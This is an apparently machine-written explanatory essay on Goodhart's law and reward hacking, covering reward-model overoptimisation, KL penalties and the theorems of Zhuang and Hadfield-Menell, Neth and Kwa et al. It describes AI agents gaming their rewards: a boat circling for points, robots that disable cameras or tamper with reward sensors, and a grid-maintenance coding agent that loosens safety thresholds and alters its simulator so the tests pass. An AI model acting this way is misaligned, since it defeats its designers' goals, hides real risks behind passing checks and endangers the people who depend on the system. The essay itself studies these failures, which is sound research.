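# Reward models and numerical criteria as proxies: why optimising a single measure has unintended effects

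## Objectives, proxies and optimisation

People often cannot measure the result they want, so they measure something close to it and try to raise that number. A school that wants educated children tracks test scores, and a company that wants its chatbot to give helpful answers tracks ratings. The result they want is the true objective, whether or not anyone could write it down, and the number they try to raise is a proxy. Economists, psychologists, management scholars and computer scientists have noticed that a proxy tends to become less reliable when people try hard to raise it. The best-known statement of this is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people make it a target.

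The usual example in machine learning is a boat-racing video game, CoastRunners, which the AI company OpenAI trained an agent to play. It used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. Most people would say that the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the company had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and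 went the wrong way on the track, the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The true objective in this example was to win the race, and the proxy was the score, which counted hits correctly. The optimiser, here the learning algorithm, worked as designed, searching for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earned a high score. The mistake was to assume that a high score would mean winning the race. That assumption is presumably reasonable for people who are trying to race, since they pass the targets on their way round.

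DeepMind (2020), another AI company, describes the same case as a failure of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps because the final outcome is too rare to learn from. These extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning roughly that the agent receives the difference between the value of its new position and that of its old one. Under such a scheme, a closed loop gives the agent no net reward, whereas the targets in the lagoon rewarded it on every lap.

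### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Goodhart's law began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Each country targeted the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown was most extreme for the measures that governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes", a wording he repeats in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (Goodhart, 2006). His own account of the episode, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a "humorous,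 throwaway line" based on limited observation. In an interview for Radix UK's *Big data*, he was still a little rueful that it had made him better known than hundreds of more serious articles had.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the regularity Goodhart's law describes can be genuine, rather than a fluke in the data, and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when someone collected the figures. Similarly, the CoastRunners score may track racing well for as long as the players race.

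The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's remark, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 discussion of audit in British universities. She was following Keith Hoskin, who had extended the remark to accountability in general a year earlier. Their version is much broader than the original, which concerned statistical relationships that a government tries to exploit, and it drops Goodhart's qualifier "tend to". Later writers have sorted the ways such relationships can fail into four variants.

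The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view independently. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in May 1974, contains what people now call Campbell's law. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's clearest case of both effects was an experiment in Texarkana, where school authorities agreed to pay outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, which made the scores a poor measure of what the children knew and also made the lessons worse. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought that some indicators, such as the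 American cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) starts from the premise that most organisms find out what is rewarded and then do it (or pretend to), "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. Kerr also describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid. New employees soon learnt the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!", because the measure missed most overpayments.

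Kerr gives several causes of such systems, including managers' fascination with an "objective" criterion. He thinks simple, quantifiable standards may work in highly predictable parts of an organisation but are likely to displace the real goal elsewhere. He also lists hypocrisy. Sometimes the rewarder is getting exactly what he wanted, whatever he claims to hope for, so the proxy matches his true objective and differs only from his publicly stated one.

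CoastRunners fits Kerr's description best. No statistic decayed and nobody falsified a record; OpenAI rewarded hits and hoped for a race.

### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) brought these concerns into machine learning in a form that researchers still use. It distinguishes two ways a designer can specify an objective that would lead to harm even with perfect learning from unlimited data.

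A side effect is a change in something that the objective does not mention. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it would take longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because they disturb surroundings that people have usually arranged to suit themselves.

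Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can turn off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make new messes to clean up.

A designer can tell a side effect from reward hacking by checking whether the task was done. The robot that broke the vase did move the box, whereas the robot with its eyes shut cleaned nothing and received as much reward as if it had. One system can show both problems. The boat's circling in the lagoon was reward hacking, while its collisions with other boats look more like side effects, damage that the score did not penalise enough to prevent.

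Amodei and colleagues list Goodhart's law as one source of reward hacking. In their example, a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses a lot of bleach when it cleans well, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. Other sources on their list have little to do with such correlations. An agent may see only part of the world it is supposed to change, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. An agent may also be able to tamper with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward. The term "Goodhart's law" therefore doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with a proxy.

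### Optimisation pressure

The harm a faulty proxy does depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a process searches for high values of the proxy. The simplest way to apply this pressure to a language model is best-of-n sampling. The model generates n separate answers to a prompt, and a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements, scores each one. The procedure keeps only the answer with the highest score. With n = 1 there is no optimisation pressure, and the expected score rises as n grows.

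Suppose that one in a thousand of a language model's answers exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores higher than any answer that doesn't. Best-of-16 sampling returns such an answer about 1.6 per cent of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63 per cent of the time. The increase comes entirely from drawing more answers, since the language model and the flaw stay the same.

The number n describes pressure for this one method only. To compare it with other methods, e.g. reinforcement learning, researchers ask how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting policy, and they measure the distance by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Take an output that the optimised policy produces. Divide the probability that the optimised policy gives it by the probability that the starting policy gave it, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. The average of this logarithm over the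 optimised policy's outputs is the KL divergence, in units called nats. In symbols, with π for the optimised policy and π₀ for the starting one:

KL(π‖π₀) = average over y drawn from π of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

It is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and it takes only a few steps to derive. Rank every possible answer by its score, and let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower than a given one. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, high values of u are more likely, with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n, and the formula follows. It gives about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so each further nat costs far more samples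 than the last. A value of 1.8 nats means that a typical winning answer is some six times as probable under best-of-16 as it was under the starting model.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation above assumes that the draws never coincide, but a model with few possible answers will repeat itself. Their counterexample is a model with two outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad one only when all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches always returning the good output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula rises without limit. At n = 16, the formula gives more than two and a half times the true divergence.

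The error hardly matters for long answers, because each possible answer usually has a very low probability. Beirami and colleagues also show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and no answer likelier than one in a million, the overshoot is less than a thousandth of a nat. The formula is unreliable for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where one answer can have a high probability.

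Many methods also use KL divergence during training, maximising the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. The designer chooses β, and a larger value penalises divergence more heavily. A small divergence suggests that the model has kept most of its earlier abilities, but it does not show whether the model moved towards the true objective or towards a flaw in the proxy, since either can produce the same divergence.

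### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

People often say that an AI system optimises only what it is given to optimise. This is literally true of best-of-n sampling, which compares the answers' scores and returns the answer with the highest, regardless of any other property.

The training algorithm searches for policies that earn reward, but the resulting policy need not seek reward or even represent it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were presumably about trash and cans. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but that gives it no reason to seize the button, since training never strengthened any computations about buttons. Turner says reward "chisels"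 habits of thought into the network, and that it is a mistake to treat reward as a statement of the system's goal.

Turner argues that policies selected for high reward need not end up seeking reward. The same reasoning would predict that humans set out to maximise their genetic fitness, because evolution selected for it, but they mostly do not. Selection for reward also selects, equally strongly, for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If an agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things.

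Turner limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives. Some other algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, provided they explore everything, which Turner thinks no agent in the real world could survive doing. He also says that he had not analysed language models. This is a serious gap, because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so that learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

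Whether reward is the target of reinforcement-learning algorithms is still disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* cites an objection by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who holds that it is for a broad range of them, and calls for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. The disagreement is partly about terminology. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that an agent acts to bring about from the metric of success that shapes it during training, and the two can differ once training stops.

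The boat example also leaves open whether the agent pursues points or has simply learnt to circle the lagoon. Telling these apart would require moving the targets. An agent that pursued points would look for the targets, while one that had learnt a habit would keep circling in empty water. Neither would race as OpenAI intended, so this kind of reward hacking does not depend on what the agent is pursuing. The distinction matters more for a system that could access its own scoring mechanism, because a policy that pursues reward has a reason to tamper with the mechanism, while one that has only learnt to circle does not.

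## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The robot that broke the vase had a reward that depended only on the box. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of omission mathematically and shows when it leaves people worse off. One referee, in the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), quotes an earlier, informal version of the idea by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a system optimising only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The paper's model also shows which extreme to expect and why.

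### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better, but raising any feature uses more resources, and only states within the resource limit are possible. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

True utility represents the true objective as a number and depends on every feature. The proxy depends on only some features and rises whenever one of them rises. The designers leave out the rest, called the unmentioned features, because they cannot list or measure every feature. An optimiser moves the world from one possible state to another until the proxy is as high as it can go.

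Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at some state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value there. If one of these features, such as the condition of the vase, were still above that value, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the proxy. This would free resources that the optimiser could use to increase a feature the proxy does count. The proxy would then rise, so the process could not have settled.

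This argument works for any method of optimisation, but it assumes that lowering a feature always frees resources. Another NeurIPS referee complained that the paper relied heavily on assumptions of this sort, and that a hasty reader might think it had shown more than it had. The assumption fails where an unmentioned feature helps to produce a measured one. If pupils of exhausted teachers do worse in tests, a school that maximises test results has a reason to let its teachers rest. The theorem predicts neglect only where features compete for the same money, time or attention.

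### A recommendation system in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the designers put these two in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being.

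The paper plots true utility rising and then falling, but it gives no numerical starting point or floors, so the figures below come from a separate calculation. Every floor is zero, and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. This uses the whole budget of 100, since 1² + 1² + 7² + 7² = 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and the optimiser raises both at the same rate while diversity and well-being fall together.

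| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility climbs from 16 to 20, the most the budget allows, and then drops to about 14.1. The two measures rise together for more than half of the proxy's rise, so early results would give the designers no reason to worry. True utility is back to 16 when the proxy reaches 14, so the whole net loss comes from the last 1 per cent of the proxy's rise.

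This happens because the rate of exchange between the features changes. At the start, a small increase in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) it reduces diversity by the same amount, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) by seven times as much. True utility gives the two features equal weight, so increasing revenue raises it at first and lowers it by the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the amount of true utility it adds per unit of extra cost. In this example, overoptimisation begins when the sensitivity of the features in the proxy drops below that of the features outside it.

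### When the loss has no limit

A fall from 16 to 14.1 is a modest loss, and it would be no larger if well-being could go below zero. A value of −3 has the same square as a value of 3, so it uses as much of the budget, and the optimiser would stop at zero anyway. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concerns cases in which lowering a feature goes on saving resources however low it gets. (They present the recommendation system as one of these cases, but the squares break that assumption for negative values.)

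The condition requires that for any level of true utility, however low, the set of all states that fit the budget and reach at least that level, ignoring the floors, is compact. For lists of numbers, this means that the set is bounded and includes its own edges. Going far enough in any direction therefore leads out of the set, because the states either exceed the budget or fall below the chosen level of utility.

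The theorem states that compactness holds if and only if every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. This means that for any proxy that omits a feature, and any level of true utility u, optimising the proxy ends with true utility at or below u, provided that the minimum value of an omitted feature is low enough.

The proof that compactness leads to harm uses the earlier trade again. Among the feasible states with true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value because the set is compact. Lowering an unmentioned feature in that state frees resources to raise a feature in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than any feasible state with true utility of at least u, so the optimiser must end up in a state with true utility below u. The trade works only if the unmentioned feature can still be lowered, which is why the floor matters.

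Compactness fails when trading one feature for another stays worthwhile however far the trade goes. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, whose sum can be at most 5. True utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Maximising the proxy therefore pushes x to its floor, as the first theorem implies, but it also maximises true utility. So neglecting a feature that the proxy omits does not always reduce true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds when returns diminish, that is, when the sensitivity of each feature falls towards zero as the feature grows, and two technical conditions are met.

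### The importance of the floor and the starting point

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deciding whether a proxy does harm. His main example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), with floors at zero. True utility is x + y, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best possible state has happiness (x) and beauty (y) both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. The optimiser reduces beauty to zero, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so happiness and true utility are both about 4.25. People who started at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, lose 1.75, while people who started at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, gain 0.25.

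Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether people end up worse off than they started. People who start at (2, 2) end up better off because beauty cannot fall below zero. If the floor were −10, the optimiser would lower beauty to −10 to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and true utility would be about −5.7. How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on how far the neglected features can fall. For example, the amount of music a school teaches cannot fall below zero, but a community's well-being can fall a long way.

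Neth also objects that compactness rules out any true utility with a lower limit. If true utility can never go below some value, the set of feasible states at or above that value includes every feasible state. Once the floors are ignored, this set extends downward without end, so it is not compact. Neth illustrates this by passing x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The states keep the same order, the optimiser behaves the same way, and people who started at (3, 3) still end up worse off, but compactness fails.

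This objection is correct about harm in general but a little unfair as a criticism of the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to characterise unlimited losses, which is a narrower task than determining whether a proxy will do damage. Such losses are impossible if utility has a lower limit.

Neth proposes two other conditions for that question. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every possible state that maximises true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy puts all the unmentioned features at their minimums, so it cannot maximise true utility when this condition holds. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum, some of whom have no representative. A good settlement would presumably not leave all the unrepresented people with nothing.

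Under Minimal Balance, maximising a proxy can still improve on the present, as it does from (2, 2). Actual Balance is a stronger condition, which holds if some unmentioned feature is above its floor now and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes people worse off than they were at the start. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2), because the best state without beauty, worth 4.25, is worse than (3, 3) but better than (2, 2).

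Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing many more papers can perhaps make up for a slight drop in their significance. Actual Balance holds if no number of papers would make up for minimal significance.

The recommendation system shows that Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. A state with no community well-being and about 5.8 of each other feature has a true utility of 17.3, which is higher than the starting value of 16. The same holds for a state with no diversity, so Actual Balance fails. Optimising the proxy still does harm, because it removes both features at once. The argument needs only the weaker condition that every possible state with all the unmentioned features at their minimum values is worse than the present.

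In both versions, a crude target is more dangerous when things are already going fairly well. People who start in a poor state have less to lose when the features it leaves out are neglected, and they may gain more from the measured feature than they lose from the others.

Neth's conditions also assume less about true utility than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only that states can be ranked from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states count as best. Someone who doubts that value can be measured in units can still accept both conditions.

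Using a proxy can still be reasonable, since finding out what matters and measuring it also takes resources. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the true utility of the best possible state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. In the example of happiness and beauty, it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. If measuring and maximising true utility would lose more utility than that, maximising happiness alone is the better choice. Neth still thinks decision theory faces a dilemma between utility functions that are too broad to write down and ones that are too narrow to trust.

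### What the model omits

The theorems describe where optimisation ends, but not how long it takes or what happens on the way. In the table, the recommendation system passes through the best possible state, but the model doesn't guarantee this, and another optimiser could reduce true utility from the first step. Real optimisers often stop long before the proxy reaches its maximum, and designers can change the proxy or halt the process. Neth admits that the results concern only the long run, though he thinks it would be foolish to count on never reaching it.

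The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth sketches a way to add it by treating each number as the expected value of a feature. The theorems still hold, but this assumes that true utility does not depend on how features vary together, such as whether the people who lose their health also lose their income. The model also omits other influences on the world. An optimiser may lack the control to push every neglected feature to its minimum, although Neth considers it unwise to rely on that.

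In the model, the features in the proxy actually improve, so the recommendation system earns the revenue it reports. Nobody behaves strategically or tampers with a measurement. The theorems therefore explain side effects much better than they explain reward hacking.

One NeurIPS referee rejected the set-up altogether because it assumes an agent that can carry out arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers design and test AI systems for limited ones. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2020, because companies use agents that write and run their own code. It still applies to narrow systems, which may be unable to affect most of what people care about.

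Finally, a proxy that leaves nothing out can still be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an AI agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. The agent has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has been trained to pursue both. With a fixed budget, it must choose between many cheap meals and fewer good ones. If the proxy gives the two features the wrong weights, the highest-scoring choice can be to sacrifice satisfaction completely. Similarly, a proxy that counts both happiness and beauty, but gives happiness at least nineteen times the weight of beauty, leads to exactly the same state as one that ignores beauty.

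*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that rewards a step towards the goal as well as the goal. An agent can remain at the intermediate step or move on to the goal, after which it has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy differs from the true reward only at the intermediate step, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for the goal. This small error is enough to stop an agent that maximises its average reward from ever moving on to the goal, because a constant small reward averages more than a large one received very rarely.

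### When the harm becomes catastrophic

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that harm can be unlimited if features can fall far enough, but they do not estimate how likely that is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to convey to an agent to make a proxy safe. They consider objectives they call consequentialist, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about.

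Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected result from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best expected result from an agent that knows its environment thoroughly but maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with such a reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is far lower, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two, so on their definition the danger comes from the agent's competence.

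Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy measures the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The measured results improve while the risk of a disastrous blackout grows. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. They concede that a designer could patch this flaw after noticing it, but they think there are too many possible flaws to exclude in advance.

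Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits required ≥ (1/p) × KL

p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent aiming at it would succeed, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages. The KL term is the divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold and one that does so with a probability slightly above the primordial value. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits.

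The factor 1/p arises because the designer must in effect supply a list of safe outcomes, since any single one may turn out to be impossible. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will on average go through a million entries to find one it can bring about.

The minimum depends heavily on the values assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, a second probability of 0.01 and p at one in a million, the KL term is about 2.3 bits and the total about 2.3 million bits. That is less than a third of a megabyte, which a designer could easily provide. Marklund and colleagues, however, define an outcome as the agent's entire history of observations. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. But the KL term grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. For that term to reach a terabyte, safe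 outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of a trillion.

The theorem also assumes that the reward for one outcome carries no information about the reward for any other. Designers rely on the opposite, since a person who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. They argue that the list would still be almost as long, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the grid keeps running", because it contains many different histories and the agent needs only one of them. If agents can generalise across such groups, the required list could be much shorter.

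The theorem is also limited to agents that maximise their proxy with full knowledge of their environment. Companies usually train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with its parameters fixed, and such a system may not be maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when these systems are safe.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Unless the uninformed policies are all equally good, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than the contemporary value, however little information the designer can convey. Pressure means the weight on the proxy relative to a KL penalty for moving away from the uninformed policies. The proof shows that the expected true reward rises as the pressure increases from zero, but it doesn't estimate how large the gain is or how much pressure is too much.

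## Why a higher score becomes weaker evidence

The recommendation system in the last section earned the revenue it reported, but most proxies are less accurate. A pupil's test mark depends partly on knowledge and partly on luck, so anyone who picks the highest of many marks will tend to pick a lucky pupil. The strength of a very high score as evidence of quality depends largely on how big the rare errors can get.

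### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. It describes a "regulator" who has the goal but can act only on the proxy.

In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that raise the score. If a school admits the applicants with the best marks in one exam, some of them will have got in through luck, and their marks in a second exam will be lower on average.

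In the extremal variant, the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design range, so its readings no longer match the damage in the worst storms.

The causal variant occurs when the regulator's action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. A planner might put windmills where a model predicts strong winds, but a large group of them slows the wind and makes the model wrong.

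The adversarial variant requires another agent with different goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failures, so best-of-n sampling can produce both. A causal failure requires an intervention in the world, such as the robot pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use indicated cleaning only until the robot began using bleach for its own sake.

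Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant the most fundamental, since no inexact measure can avoid it. It is also simple enough to calculate.

### A score made of quality and error

Suppose that

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer scores 4. Since quality and error have the same distribution, neither is likelier than the other to account for the high score, so their expected values are equal. They must add up to 4, so the expected quality is 2.

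The full calculation also gives the spread. For an answer with score s, the probability density of quality q is proportional to

exp(−q²/2) × exp(−(s − q)²/2)

The first factor is the density of that quality, and the second is the density of the error needed to make up the rest of the score. As a function of q, the product is proportional to exp(−(q − s/2)²), which is a normal distribution with mean s/2 and variance 1/2. An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected quality of 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

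If the two variances differ, the expected quality is the score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance. With an error standard deviation of 2, a score of 4 implies an expected quality of only 0.8.

The same discount applies to best-of-n sampling. If quality and error have equal variances, the winner of 16 draws has an average score of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25. For the winner of 1,000 draws, the average score is 4.6 and the average quality is 2.3. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

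In this example, each extra point of score raises expected quality by half a point, whether the score is 1 or 10. The gap between score and expected quality grows as the score rises, but the answer with the highest score still has the highest expected quality. When errors are normally distributed and independent, selecting for a high score improves quality by less than the score suggests, but it does not cause overoptimisation.

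### When extreme scores are mostly error

The result changes if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. A scoring program with a bug that occasionally adds an enormous bonus would have roughly this kind of error.

The table compares normal error with error that follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. Both errors have a variance of 3, and quality is standard normal in both cases.

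| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

At low scores, the heavy-tailed proxy is the better of the two because most of its errors are small. With this proxy, expected quality peaks at about 1 when the score is between 3 and 4. Above that, a higher score is evidence of lower quality, as expected quality falls back towards the average of 0.

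The score is the sum of an answer's quality and an error. When both are normally distributed, very large values of either are so rare that a score of 20 usually comes from high quality and high error together. If the error has a heavy tail instead, a single huge error is much more likely than that combination. The error then accounts for nearly the whole score, and the answer is about as good as one picked at random.

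Extreme scores become unreliable evidence of quality when errors have a heavier tail than quality does. If quality and error have the same distribution (with a finite mean), the expected quality is still half the score, even when both tails are heavy, because the symmetry argument above does not depend on the bell curve.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. Suppose only outputs that score above a threshold are kept, and the threshold is raised without limit. If error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of the remaining outputs falls back to the average for all outputs. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

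The second result requires the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the proxy scores every answer perfectly except those with a quality between −1 and 1. These middling answers receive a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But at high scores, middling answers with a large positive error are far more common than excellent answers, so they make up most of the top scores. The paper gives the limit of expected quality as 0, but it is actually 1, because middling answers with a quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. The paper's conclusion that quality stops improving is still correct.

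### Why a KL penalty may not help

Companies usually apply a KL penalty when they train chatbots on human feedback, hoping to keep the model in the range where the reward is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. If the starting model's scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

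Their proof constructs the policy. It behaves like the starting model almost all the time, but with a small probability c/t it produces an output that scores above t. This adds roughly c or more to the average score, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(t) )

where P(t) is the starting model's own probability of scoring above t. As t increases, the first factor shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The logarithm grows, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the product falls to zero. With a light tail the logarithm can keep pace with t, and the cost does not vanish.

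With the heavy-tailed error in the table, a policy can raise its average score through error while diverging very little from the original policy. If one answer in a hundred has an error above 1,000, the average score rises by about 15 and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. If one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average gain is the same and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. Best-of-4 sampling, by comparison, produces a divergence of about 0.6 nats.

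Such a policy does not improve quality. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality is light-tailed, its average must stay close to the starting model's when the divergence is small. They call losing all the benefit of optimisation "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy need not be worse than the starting model. When errors and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected quality without limit.

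The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Many policies can earn a high penalised reward, and Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty would more likely let both score and divergence grow. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence to a fixed value. Under that constraint, once the score is high, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme and offset the extra divergence by letting the quality of its other answers drop.

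Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two openly available models: one built on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens could have had heavy or light tails.

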